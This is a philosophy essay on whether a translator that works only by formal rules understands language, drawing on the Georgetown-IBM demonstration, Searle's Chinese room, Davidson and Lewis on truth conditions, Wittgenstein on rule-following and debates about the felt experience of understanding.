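# Human Understanding and Translation by Rule: Qualia, Association and Awareness of Meaning

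## The argument that a rule-following translator does not understand

Translation by rule means turning sentences of one language into another by following instructions that refer only to the form and order of the symbols, such as the letters a word ends in or the word before it. A rule-following translator is any person or machine that translates, or answers questions in a language, using only such instructions. Engineers first built such translators in the 1950s, and philosophers have argued for almost as long about whether a good enough one would understand the sentences it handles.

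The usual first reaction is that a rule-following translator would not understand what it translates. A person who understands a sentence seems to have something besides the ability to produce the right output, but it is hard to say what. Three common candidates are a felt quality that goes with understanding, the ideas that words call up, and awareness of what one is saying and that one understands it. Each is the basis for an argument that the translator does not understand. The question has become more practical because language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, can now translate, hold conversations and pass professional examinations without hand-written rules of language.

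### Six rules for Russian

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University held the first public demonstration of a computer translating between languages at IBM's headquarters in New York. The computer, an IBM 701, translated Russian into English using only 250 dictionary entries and six rules. Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist, developed both. An operator who knew no Russian typed in more than sixty sentences, most of them short statements about organic chemistry, and the computer translated them.

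People who knew no Russian had translated Russian by rule before the computer did. Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that they tested the procedure by hand, finding the card for each word of a sentence and then following the rules. IBM's press release described them as government officials and others in Washington.

Each dictionary entry was a whole Russian word, a stem or an ending. It gave one or two English equivalents and up to three number codes. The first code determines which rule applies at that entry. The second and third codes matter only to the neighbours, because most of the rules come down to checking whether the entry before or after carries a certain number. The punched card that IBM handed out to spectators bore the sentence *Kachyestvo uglya opryedyelyayetsya kaloryiynostjyu*, and these are the entries it needs, with the codes that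 Garvin published in 1967:

| Entry | First equivalent | Second equivalent | First code | Second code | Third code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *kachyestvo* | quality | the quality | 151 | 222 | – |
| *ugl-* | coal | angle | 121 | – | 25 |
| *-ya* | of | (nothing) | 131 | 221 | 25 |
| *opryedyelyayetsya* | is determined | – | – | – | – |
| *kaloryiynost-* | calory content | – | – | – | – |
| *-jyu* | by | (nothing) | 131 | – | – |

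A tester with the cards would proceed as follows.

1. *Kachyestvo* has the first code 151. The rule for 151 is to take the second equivalent if the next word has 25 as a third code, and otherwise the first. The stem *ugl-* has 25, so the tester writes "the quality".
2. *Ugl-* has 121, and the rule for 121 is to check the second code of what follows: 221 means the first equivalent, 222 the second. The ending *-ya* has 221. The tester writes "coal".
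3. *-ya* has 131. Here the tester looks back for a third code of 23. If there is one, the second equivalent goes in and the order stays as it is; if not, the first equivalent goes in and the order reverses. There is no 23, so "of" goes in front of "coal".
4. *Opryedyelyayetsya* has no codes, and the tester copies its only equivalent, "is determined".
5. The same goes for *kaloryiynost-*, "calory content".
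6. *-jyu* has 131 again, there is again no 23 before it, and "by" goes in front of "calory content".

The result is "The quality of coal is determined by calory content." The two rules not used here are variations on the others. One swaps two words, so that *gyeneral mayor* becomes "major general", and the other chooses between equivalents by checking the preceding text instead of the following text.

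If the second word were *ugla* instead of *uglya*, its ending would have the code 222 rather than 221, and step 2 would give "angle". A Russian reader knows that one word has to do with fuel and the other with geometry, while the tester translates both correctly from a difference of one digit.

The tester works with syntax, which is the form of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and can do without semantics, which is what the symbols mean. A librarian who can't read Polish can still use syntax to shelve Polish novels in alphabetical order. The words "exit" and "sortie" differ in form, but they have the same semantics on a sign over a door.

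The six rules involved little linguistic skill. They offered at most two equivalents and checked only adjacent items, and Garvin fitted many of the codes to the demonstration sentences. For example, the verb *yavlyayetsya* is translated as "appears" or "constitutes" according to a code on the word before it. "Vladimir" has the code for "appears" because in the demonstration Vladimir appears for work late in the morning. In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, the deciding code is on "compounds", although the grammatical subject is "science". Hutchins calls this a bit of trickery, and the Georgetown researchers abandoned the coding after a few months. But the philosophical question does not depend on how good this system was, because in the thought experiments we suppose that somebody has written rules that always work.

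### A stadium and a locked room

The idea of a person carrying out a program is older than the demonstration. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a program written in English for a person to follow, and he wrote one that played chess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the operator does not need to know how to play chess, or even that the symbols on the paper relate to a game.

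The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, a physicist whose real name was Mickevich, applied the idea to translation in his 1961 short story "The Game". hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (2018) gives the story in English. Fourteen hundred delegates to a congress of young mathematicians agree to spend a Sunday in Lenin Stadium playing what Professor Zarubin calls a purely mathematical game. They sit in numbered blocks, and each of them receives a binary number from a neighbour, performs a small operation on it and passes the result on. The narrator only has to cut off everything after the first four digits. Nobody can see the point, and towards the end a bored student from Saratov walks out.

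The next day Zarubin asks the players whether anyone knows what they did in the stadium, and then whether anyone speaks Portuguese. The answer to both questions is no. He reads out a Portuguese sentence and then the Russian translation they had made of it by acting as the components of a Soviet computer, the Ural. The Georgian delegation had served as the memory, the Ukrainians had the grammatical rules and the Russians had the dictionary. In the English version of the story, the translation is "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt". The last word should be "effort". It was wrong because somebody had left or broken the rules, and none of the players could have noticed the mistake.

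Zarubin concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. One delegate objects that single neurons have no thoughts either. Many philosophers would say roughly the same about the next case, which is much more famous.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are squiggles to him. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those of the first by their shapes, and a third, with more rules for choosing which characters to hand back in response. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and what he hands back his answers. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside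 can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Retellings often omit this half of the set-up, but the comparison depends on it. Judged from outside the room, his English and Chinese answers are equally good, yet he understands every word of the English and none of the Chinese. To produce the Chinese answers he follows the same program a computer would run, so Searle argues that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

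Searle's man has a harder job than the Georgetown machine. Searle's article targeted programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, almost everyone says no, although the story doesn't state this. A translator could put the story into Russian line by line without settling the question. Answering it requires facts about restaurants and angry customers, which Schank's programs took from stored packages of background information called "scripts", the source of the first batch's name.

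Answering questions demands more than translating does, but translating well demands some of the same knowledge. Rosenfelder's *Understanding the Chinese Room*, an essay very critical of Searle, repeats an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The authorities arrested the women because they advocated revolution." French has a masculine and a feminine "they", so anyone translating the sentence into French has to decide who was advocating revolution. Grammar does not settle that, so the translator has to know that authorities do not usually advocate revolution.

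The cases also differ in how much the people in them can read. The testers in Washington could read the English they produced, so by the end they knew what each Russian sentence meant. Dneprov's mathematicians saw only binary numbers and did not know that the task involved language. Searle's man probably guesses that he is handling a language, but he cannot read the text he receives or the text he produces.

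What does Searle have in the case of English, then, that he lacks in the case of Chinese? His first answer is the obvious one, that he knows what the English sentences mean. He then asks what this knowledge consists in, and his answer is intentionality, the property of being about something. A craving for chocolate is about chocolate. A vague unease with no object is not about anything, and so it lacks intentionality. On Searle's view the brain produces intentionality through its physical and chemical powers, while a program has syntax and no semantics. (In later writings he tied the point to consciousness as well.)

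### The argument and its three versions

Rosenfelder reports that Searle's talk of intentionality sounds to his critics like magic. Whether or not that is fair, it is hard to know what to look for when somebody says that intentionality is missing. The three-part argument puts something more familiar in its place:

1. People who understand a language have a certain feature.
2. A rule-following translator lacks that feature.
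3. Understanding requires it.

Therefore the rule-following translator does not understand.

All sides agree that the translator has procedural competence, the ability to carry out a task correctly regardless of what accompanies the performance. A schoolchild who divides fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying has this competence, whether or not the child knows why the method works. They disagree about whether understanding a language takes more.

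The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone, but premise 1 helps us check premise 3. If some people understand perfectly well without the feature, then understanding does not require it, and we can establish this without examining any machine.

In one version of the argument, the feature the translator lacks is a felt quality. Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, or what it is like to be in a mental state, such as the sourness of a lemon to the person tasting it. Felt understanding is what it is like to grasp the meaning of words, as opposed to merely hearing or seeing them. A Russian and a visitor who speaks no Russian can listen to the same weather forecast and, it seems, have quite different experiences of it. According to premise 2, the translator has nothing like the Russian's experience. The man in the room can support this premise by reporting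 that the characters are just squiggles to him. The IBM 701 gives no such report, so in its case the premise rests on the assumption that a machine of that kind has no experiences at all.

The second candidate is association, the tendency of one idea to activate others according to the strength of the learned links between them, as "salt" brings "pepper" to mind. In a 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, excerpted in Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter describes reading the original, letting its ideas set off related ideas until they form a "rich halo" of scenarios, and only then beginning to write in the second language. The Georgetown entry for *ugl-*, by contrast, consists of two English words and the numbers 121 and 25, with nothing to link coal to smoke, mines or a cold house. In this version of the argument, premise 2 refers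 to this sort of lack.

The remaining candidate is meta-level awareness, which is awareness of one's own mental activity, and here particularly of what one's words mean and whether one understands them. Readers exercise it when they reach the bottom of a page and realise that they took none of it in. Dneprov's mathematicians had no such awareness of the Portuguese sentence. They could not tell that the last word had come out garbled, because they did not know there were any words.

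Searle's man is a more awkward example, because he knows that he does not understand Chinese. He is aware of his own state but not of what the characters mean, so this version of premise 2 has to be about awareness of meaning, or about both kinds of awareness together. Searle would not put the point this way. He says outright in the article that the computer's problem is not a lack of second-order information about what its symbols mean. The symbols have no meaning to the computer, so there is nothing for such information to be about.

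These arguments share a form, but each can fail without the others. If some machine had a dense web of associations, premise 2 of the association version would be false of that machine, and the felt version would be unaffected. Premise 1 of the felt version would be doubtful if people regularly understood what they read without any special feeling, but that would not count against the association version. Hofstadter's description itself separates the two, since the essay adds that most of the halo is unconscious, and an unconscious association does not directly contribute to how anything feels.

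Because qualia, association and awareness of meaning are separate features, the argument must use the same one in all three premises. In conversation, people easily move from "it feels nothing" to "it doesn't connect the word with anything" to "it doesn't know what it's saying", as if these were one complaint. If only some of the premises are supported for each feature, combining the three versions does not produce a sound argument.

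The word "requires" in premise 3 is also imprecise. In the strict sense, it means that nobody ever understands without the feature. The conclusion then follows with certainty, but one clear case of understanding without the feature is enough to refute the premise. Something can also be necessary for understanding without being part of it. An adult who understands Russian as a second language must have learned it, but the lessons are long over and are not part of following a conversation today.

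Someone may mean instead that the feature is part of understanding, as knowing the tune is part of knowing a song. This claim is more informative about what understanding consists of, but it may prove less about the translator. A person who knows the words of a song but not the tune still half knows it, and a translator that lacked the feature might likewise have the rest of understanding. The conclusion that it has no understanding at all requires a further premise, that the missing part is essential. Searle wants this stronger conclusion. He accepts that his own understanding comes in degrees, best in English, weaker in French and weaker still in German, but he puts the computer's understanding at zero.

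The weakest reading is that the feature is good evidence of understanding. This is easy to accept, but it supports the argument much less than it appears to. Suppose that one Russian speaker in a hundred holds a certificate in the language and that nobody else does. Holding the certificate then proves that a person speaks Russian, but lacking it shows almost nothing, because 99 per cent of Russian speakers lack it too. Learning that someone has no certificate multiplies the odds that they speak Russian by 0.99. The three-part argument starts from the absence of a feature, so on this reading it needs a feature that is nearly always present in those who understand, not just one that is rare in those who do not.

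In ordinary life, people mostly rely on the evidential reading. A teacher who asks whether the class has followed treats the pupils' awareness of their own understanding as a sign of it. The teacher can still find, when marking the homework, that a pupil who said no had understood perfectly well.

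## Why translating a sentence is not yet understanding it

A rule of translation links one sentence to another, whereas a person who understands a sentence knows something about the world, such as what would make the sentence true. This objection to the idea that translating by rule amounts to understanding does not depend on feelings, associations or awareness.

### Hungarian into Basque

The manual below turns a few Hungarian sentences into Basque. It works for sentences that consist of *A*, then a word from the first three rows, then a word from the last two.

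| Hungarian | Basque |
|---|---|
| *ház* | *etxe* |
| *ló* | *zaldi* |
| *szén* | *ikatz* |
| *fehér* | *zuri* |
| *fekete* | *beltz* |

To translate such a sentence, a person leaves out *A*, replaces the other two words with their partners, adds *-a* to each, and writes *da* at the end.

A reader who knows neither Hungarian nor Basque can use the manual to translate *A ló fehér* correctly as *Zaldia zuria da*, and can do the same for all six sentences it covers. But suppose a farmer shows the reader round a farm and asks whether *A ló fehér* is true there. The reader can inspect everything on the farm and still have no idea, even with the Basque translation.

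It would help the reader to learn that *A ló fehér* means that the horse is white, because they would then know to find the horse and check its colour. They couldn't tell from this alone whether *ló* or *fehér* stands for the horse, but it would be fairly clear once they also learned that *A ló fekete* means that the horse is black.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in his 1973 paper "Radical Interpretation" that being able to translate a sentence is not enough to understand it. Lepore's *Conditions on Understanding Language* explains the argument by distinguishing three languages: the one we translate from, the one we translate into, and the one in which we state the translations. If only the third is English, someone who knows only English can understand the whole translation manual. Ludwig's *Truth-theoretic Semantics and Its Limits* (2017) likewise observes that one can know what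 a translation manual states without understanding either of the languages it connects.

The point is easy to miss because in most manuals people use, two of the three languages are the same. An English phrasebook for Hungary gives "horse" for *ló*, and a traveller learns from it what *ló* means, but only because the traveller already knows what "horse" means. The phrasebook doesn't contain that information. The testers in Washington who read their own English output were in the same position as the traveller.

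Lepore illustrates the difference with two statements about an Italian sentence: that *Sta nevicando* translates the English sentence "It is snowing", and that *Sta nevicando* means that it is snowing. The first is about two strings of words, and a person must have some acquaintance with the English one to know it. The second is about an Italian sentence and the weather. Italians who have never heard English know it, just as we can truthfully report that Galileo said that the earth moves, although he did not say it in English.

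The philosopher David Lewis made a similar complaint a few years before Davidson. In the 1960s Jerrold Katz, Jerry Fodor and Paul Postal had proposed to describe the meanings of sentences by translating them into a notation of "semantic markers". Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, calls the notation Markerese and objects that we can know how an English sentence translates into it without knowing the conditions under which the sentence would be true. He holds that "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics." He adds that translation into Latin might serve as well, except that its designers could make Markerese less ambiguous than Latin.

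According to Lewis, the meaning of a sentence determines whether it is true in various possible states of affairs, at various times and places, and for various speakers. Anyone who knows what "Here there are tigers" means can work out whether it is true, given a place and the facts about its wildlife, but someone who has only the Markerese translation can't.

In a 1975 passage that Lepore quotes, Fodor rejects Lewis's objection on the grounds that every theory of meaning has to use words, and words are no help to someone who doesn't already understand them. For example, "*A ló fehér* is true if and only if the horse is white" is no use to a person who can't read English. That is true, but Lepore answers that it is beside the point, because Lewis's objection concerns people who do understand the statement. Someone who understands a statement about translation may still have no idea what the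 Hungarian sentence means, whereas this is hardly possible if they understand a suitable statement of its truth condition.

A correct statement of a sentence's truth conditions doesn't always give its meaning. The German sentence *Schnee ist weiss* is true if and only if snow is white. Since snow is white and grass is green, it is also correct, in the logician's sense of "if and only if", that *Schnee ist weiss* is true if and only if grass is green, but nobody could learn German from that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives two replies on Davidson's behalf. The first is that statements of truth conditions must hold as laws. If snow were some other colour, the German sentence would be false even if grass were green. The second is that a theory that connects *Schnee* with grass will give the wrong truth conditions for many other sentences, and will fit badly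 with the evidence of German speakers who point at snow and call it *Schnee*.

Ludwig defends Davidson's approach but concedes that a statement of what a sentence means gives insight only to someone who is already competent in a language, so it can't explain what that competence is. He concludes that to avoid this circularity, we have to relate words to the roles they play in communication and describe those roles in more basic terms.

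### Looking things up for ever

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the same circle with the example of trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. When you look up a word, you find only more characters to look up. You could go on forever without learning what any of them stands for.

Harnad allowed that an adult who already speaks another language might learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts, but they could draw on a language they already knew and on their knowledge of the world. In his harder case, someone has to learn Chinese from the dictionary as a first language, without either of these. He concluded that some symbols, though not all, need grounding, which means they must be connected to the things they stand for through perception and action. If you can recognise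 horses and stripes and know the words for them, a dictionary can teach you what "zebra" means, even if you have never seen one.

Rules lead to a similar difficulty. One rule in the Hungarian manual is to replace each word with "its partner". A perverse reader might take the partner of *ló* to be the Basque word one row down. We could add a rule that partners are in the same row, but the reader could misread that rule too, as well as any further rule we added to explain it.

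Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses a pupil of this sort in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher has taught the pupil to write out number series and has tested him on numbers up to 1000. The pupil now continues the series "+2" past 1000 and writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil says he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil may naturally understand the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because they fit the pupil's reading as well as the teacher's. An imagined speaker later concludes, "Whatever I do is, on some interpretation, in accord with the rule."

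This is a problem for the idea that understanding a sign means having another sign or rule that interprets it. One would have to understand the second sign too, which on this view takes a third. Either the series never ends and nobody understands anything, or at some point people take a sign in the right way without interpreting it. According to *The Paradox in PU § 201*, Wittgenstein is attacking the idea that an interpretation must always come between an expression and its meaningful use.

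Wittgenstein's own explanation appeals to ordinary training and practice. In *Philosophical Investigations*, he describes people who have been trained so that they all take the same step when given the order "add 3". For them, he says, the order completely determines every step. Similarly, he says that a wish to play chess is connected with the rules of chess through the list of rules, the teaching of the game and the daily practice of playing it. The American philosopher Saul Kripke later found a more alarming idea in the same part of the book, a sceptical challenge to whether there are any facts about what words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) is mainly about this challenge. But the regress is a problem for the "further sign" theory of understanding whether or not Kripke is right.

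The regress doesn't distinguish people from machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nothing inside a computer literally reads the data, and voltages make transistors change state. So machines also respond to signs without an interpretation in between. Wittgenstein would probably deny that this is enough for following a rule. He notes that the parts of a real machine can bend, break off or melt, so what the machine does can't be the standard for what it should do. But the pupil's behaviour doesn't set the standard for "+2" either.

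### An inner code

Some philosophers think that people understand language by translating it. On Fodor's view, people think in an inner code, often called Mentalese, and a listener's mind translates English sentences into it. Stephen Schiffer imagined a man, Harvey, whose mind works this way. When somebody speaks to Harvey, his mind uses an internal manual to match the English sentence with its Mentalese counterpart, and he forms a belief about what the speaker said. The manual does not specify what any expression stands for, in English or in Mentalese.

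The regress seems to refute this view, since Harvey would have to understand his Mentalese sentences too. Lepore reports the standard answer, which comes from Gilbert Harman, that we have thoughts rather than understand them. It would be odd to say that a man thinks it's raining but doesn't understand his thought, unless we meant that he was confused about what rain is.

This saves Harvey from the regress only because the last stage involves no translation. People may translate English into an inner code, and perhaps that code into another, but they can't translate every code into a further one. Something other than translation has to make the Mentalese word for horses be about horses.

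Lepore thinks that even one stage of translation isn't enough for understanding. Suppose Maria says *Sta nevicando* to Massimo, and he finds himself believing, correctly, that she said it's snowing. He has no beliefs about what the Italian words mean, and if asked why he thinks Maria said that, he can only answer that he just does. Lepore argues that Massimo doesn't understand Italian because he has no reason for his belief, and that to understand it he would need to know, at least tacitly, what the words mean. The argument relies on Davidson's principle that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. Lepore admits to knowing no general argument for this principle, so the case is puzzling but falls short of a refutation.

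If a person's inner symbols can be about horses without further translation, why couldn't a computer's symbols be? Searle argues that they can't, at least not because of the program the computer runs.

### Syntax, semantics and cakes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument in the form that Searle published in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
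3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantic content nor is sufficient for it.

Therefore programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

Searle supports premise 3 with the Chinese room. He needs the claim that *running* rules that link symbols to symbols can't produce understanding. Lewis and Davidson show that a person can *know* all such rules without knowing what the symbols mean, which is a different claim. The two are easy to confuse in Searle's example because the man in the room both knows the rules and carries them out.

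The most common reply, the systems reply, holds that the whole system understands Chinese although the man doesn't, much as a whole brain understands English although no neuron does. The system includes the man, the rulebook, the stored Chinese text and the paper for intermediate results. On this view, the man does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody expects the processor alone to understand anything.

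Searle answers by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook and the data, does all the work in his head, and leaves the room. He can now hold conversations in Chinese outdoors. He contains the whole system, yet he still doesn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

This seems to deal with the systems reply, but not with the related virtual-mind reply. According to this reply, a running program may create a new agent that is neither Searle nor the whole system, just as a games console can run a character who is not the console. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument for it by the philosopher David Cole. Suppose people ask the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers will not give Searle's height or Searle's breakfast. The program might also answer questions in Korean, with different memories and opinions, and deny in each language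 that it knows the other. If anybody in the room understands Chinese, it is not Searle, so we cannot conclude from his failure to understand it whether anybody else does.

The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that carrying out a program could produce an understanding that has no effect on the consciousness of the person doing it. Many people will agree. Still, a lot happens in people's heads without their knowledge. In Jack Copeland's example, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parts of the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, in people who could not solve them on paper.

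None of this shows that the memorised program creates someone who understands Chinese. The only evidence for such a person is the fluent answers, which show only the procedural competence that both sides already accept. But Searle argues that running a program is *never* enough for understanding, so his opponents can block his conclusion by pointing to a possibility he has not ruled out.

David Chalmers goes after the form of the argument instead, with a parody:

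1. Recipes are purely syntactic.
2. Cakes are crumbly.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.

Therefore following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The premises resemble Searle's, but the conclusion is absurd, because what is true of a text need not be true of the process of carrying it out. A recipe on paper has no crumbs, but a cook who follows it combines flour, eggs and heat, which produce crumbs. Similarly, as Daniel Dennett points out, a program on a shelf can't even add two numbers. A computer running that program, however, is a complicated physical system with causes and effects.

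Searle can reply that the crumbs come from the flour, which the recipe specifies, while a program specifies no materials at all. In a 2010 summary that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argues roughly that "same program" applies regardless of what the system is made of, so it leaves out the special powers of the brain. You don't get a cake if you follow a cake recipe with sand, but you can play the same game of chess with wooden pieces, plastic ones or bottle tops. Whether Searle is right depends on whether understanding is more like a cake or a game of chess, and the three premises don't settle that.

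### A camera for the room

Defenders of the robot reply concede more to Searle. They agree that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is. Most people know because they have seen, made or eaten hamburgers, or can at least relate them to things they have seen and eaten. So defenders propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras, microphones and arms, and letting it learn about hamburgers as a child does. Harnad proposes the same remedy for the dictionary problem.

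Searle replies that the sensors would only supply more symbols. He imagines a ticker tape in the room printing binary digits, and extends the rulebook to cover them. The digits come from a video camera, but the man doesn't know that. They only give him more work, and he is no nearer to knowing what the Chinese characters mean.

Fodor disagreed with Searle about this in 1980, although he accepted that running the right program is not enough by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that Searle had shown only that one kind of causal connection, with a man sitting in the robot's head, is the wrong kind, which does not rule out every other kind. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

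Several philosophers have since tried to explain how a system's internal states get their meaning. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls externalist theories, a system has the concept of a kiwi if it uses some internal state to represent kiwis, and that state has a suitable causal connection to the presence of kiwis around it. On such a theory, it doesn't matter that the man can't tell what the ticker tape is about, because the connection can exist without his knowing of it. Internalist theories instead explain meaning by connections within the system, so that a state represents kiwis because of its links to states for "bird" and "flightless". Harnad's dictionary is awkward for these theories because it has many such links, and they all lead to more Chinese.

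Defenders of machines who give the robot reply have to concede that, as Tim Crane remarks, thinking can't be simply the manipulation of symbols if meaning depends on the outside world. Crane himself ends up accepting a version of the reply. Lewis and Davidson established a similar point about translation. Rules that link symbols only to other symbols don't specify what any of them is about, so a translator that has only those rules lacks something needed for understanding.

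It is a further claim that the missing thing is a feeling, a set of associations or a kind of self-awareness. A warm sense of comprehension at the words *A ló fehér* would not help the reader with the Hungarian manual find the horse. Nor would it help if long practice with the manual made *ló* bring *fehér* and *fekete* to mind. The reader is already aware of not understanding Hungarian, and that awareness doesn't help either. It would help if the farmer pointed at a horse and said *ló*.

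Searle would object that the reader must be conscious to learn anything from this. On his view, a state can't really be about something unless it is at least potentially conscious. Externalists deny this. A photograph of Alan Turing is of Turing because of how it came about, even if everyone who looks at it mistakes him for someone else, and the photograph is not conscious. Dennett accuses Searle of conflating two claims, that syntax can't produce meaning and that syntax can't produce consciousness of meaning. Searle may have good reasons to think that the two are connected, but Lewis's and Davidson's arguments don't provide them, since those arguments would be just as good if understanding involved no conscious experience.

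## What it feels like to understand a sentence

Premise 1 of the felt-quality version is that people who understand a language have an experience of understanding it. Almost everyone accepts that getting a joke or understanding a sentence often comes with some kind of experience, though not every mental state does. The philosopher Declan Smithies notes in *The Nature of Cognitive Phenomenology* (2013) that a person can go on believing that it's Tuesday through a dreamless sleep. The disagreement is about what the experience of understanding consists of.

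When somebody tells you that your train leaves in four minutes, you hear the voice. You may also picture the platform, repeat "four minutes" to yourself and feel your stomach tighten. According to the thesis of cognitive phenomenology, this list leaves out what it is like to grasp that the train leaves in four minutes. This matters to the three-part argument because someone who knows no English could hear the same voice, picture a platform and have a tight stomach. If the list is complete, no part of the experience is unique to people who understand the sentence.

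### Jack and Jacques

Philosophers usually use contrast cases to argue that understanding a sentence affects what the experience is like. They look for two experiences in which a person hears, sees, imagines and physically feels the same things, but understands the sentence in only one. If the experiences still feel different, the difference must come from the understanding. A critic can deny that they feel different, or can find an overlooked difference in sensation.

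In the best-known case, from Galen Strawson's 1994 book *Mental Reality*, Jack, who speaks only English, and Jacques, who speaks only French, listen to the same news broadcast in French. The same sound reaches both men, but Strawson holds that they have different experiences because only Jacques understands the broadcast. Mette Hansen, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology*, shortens the broadcast to one sentence, *La vie est belle* ("Life is beautiful").

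Jack and Jacques probably do have different experiences, but part of the difference is in how the French sounds. Jacques hears separate words where Jack hears a continuous stream. Learning a language also changes which sounds a person can tell apart. In Smithies's examples, English speakers hear a difference between "raw" and "law" that Japanese speakers don't, and Chinese speakers hear a difference between the "t" in "ton" and the "t" in "stun" that English speakers don't. If we trained Jack to pick out every sound and word boundary in French without teaching him what any of the words mean, his experience would become more like Jacques's, but it is hard to say how much.

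Telling Jack what the sentence means would not make his experience match Jacques's either. Nes (2016), in *On What We Experience When We Hear People Speak*, compares two people who hear Italian with an English translation alongside, as in a subtitled film, when only one of them needs the translation. Both end up knowing what the speaker said, yet hearing the speech still seems different for the fluent listener. Nes thinks this is because the fluent listener takes in the meaning immediately, much as we see that someone is sad. If that's right, some of what strikes us about Jacques is how directly he understands, and a person can grasp what the sentence means without that directness.

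In *The Phenomenology of Cognition*, Pitt (2004) replaces the two listeners with one reader, who reads a sentence first without understanding it and then with understanding. One of his examples is "The boy the man the girl saw chased fled." It is grammatical, but most people can't follow it until they learn that the girl saw a man, the man chased a boy, and the boy fled. Pitt adds an example with easy grammar, because a critic might say that the reader of the first only learns to group the words differently: "The rhodomontade of ululating funambulists is never idoneous." He expects this sentence to feel different once the reader learns that it means the rant of howling tightrope walkers is never appropriate.

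Fung (2021), in *Dialogue and Cognitive Phenomenology*, accepts the thesis but doubts that these examples will persuade even a neutral reader. Someone who has just looked up the words may silently say "howling tightrope walkers" in place of the original, or picture them, and then the two readings differ in inner speech or imagery. Practising until the hard words come naturally doesn't help, because by then the reader no longer remembers the first reading well enough. Fung compares the reader to audiophiles, who often admit they can't reliably compare two pairs of earphones unless they listen to one soon after the other.

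### Going to the bank

An ambiguous sentence avoids most of these problems. If someone says "I am going to the bank", you can take it as about money or a river. The listener, the language and the sounds are the same both times, and the words are easy. Smithies points out that such cases also count against the idea that understanding brings only a general "Aha!" feeling. You understand the sentence either way, so a feeling common to all understanding could not explain the difference.

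A sceptic can still appeal to images and emotions, such as picturing a muddy slope or briefly worrying about an overdraft. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansen finds this less convincing than the objection to Jack and Jacques, because people can apparently understand the sentence either way without picturing anything or caring about it. Hansen concludes that *if* the two readings feel different, felt understanding is the most plausible explanation.

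The sceptic's other reply is that the sentence feels the same whichever meaning the listener gives it. A listener who takes "bank" to mean a riverbank may ask about fishing, and one who thinks of money may ask about opening hours. But these different responses don't show that their experiences differed when they heard the sentence.

Readers can try this themselves, but the test is less clean than it looks. In ordinary conversation, context makes clear which bank the speaker means, and the listener doesn't notice the other meaning. To compare the meanings, someone has to switch between them on purpose, which is hard to do without picturing a river. Fung has a similar worry about "Time flies!", which can also be an order to time insects with a stopwatch. Readers may need an image to understand the odd meaning, or may hear the words in a commanding tone.

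Fung proposes a different contrast, between reading an email exchange that makes sense and reading one whose messages hardly connect. Both use simple sentences and ordinary words with ordinary meanings. According to Fung, the coherent exchange feels different because the reader seems to notice logical relations between the messages, such as one answering another. A sceptic could say that the exchanges feel different just because the disconnected one is more puzzling, and puzzlement is an emotion.

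### Knowing what you are thinking

Pitt also has an argument that doesn't rely on comparing experiences. Imagine that you are on a bus, wondering whether you locked the front door, and a friend asks what you are thinking about. You can answer straight away, without observing your own behaviour or working it out. Pitt calls this sort of knowledge immediate, by which he means that it is conscious, introspective and not inferred from anything else. His argument has two premises, which he labels K1 and K2:

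- **K1:** People can immediately identify their own conscious thoughts.
- **K2:** They could not do so unless each type of conscious thought had a feel that occurs in no other kind of mental state, that differs from the feel of every other thought, and that makes it the thought it is.

Therefore each type of conscious thought has such a feel. This applies to language because, in Pitt's view, people who understand a sentence think the thought it expresses.

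Pitt supports K2 by comparing introspection with perception. You see that an apple is rotten because it looks a certain way to you. If a nearby dog merely caused you to think "that's a dog", without your attending to how it looked, you would not have *seen* that it was a dog. Pitt argues that you likewise can't recognise a thought unless it appears to you in some way. He adds that conscious states can't seem to be something they aren't. A pain can't feel like a pleasure, although a green apple can look brown in odd light. He concludes that whatever lets you recognise a thought must be what makes it that thought.

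Pitt rejects the obvious alternative that people know what they are thinking because they hear the words in their heads. He argues that sentences in the head are no more thoughts than sentences on paper are. A three-year-old could replay "muons and neutrinos are leptons" in her head without thinking about particles.

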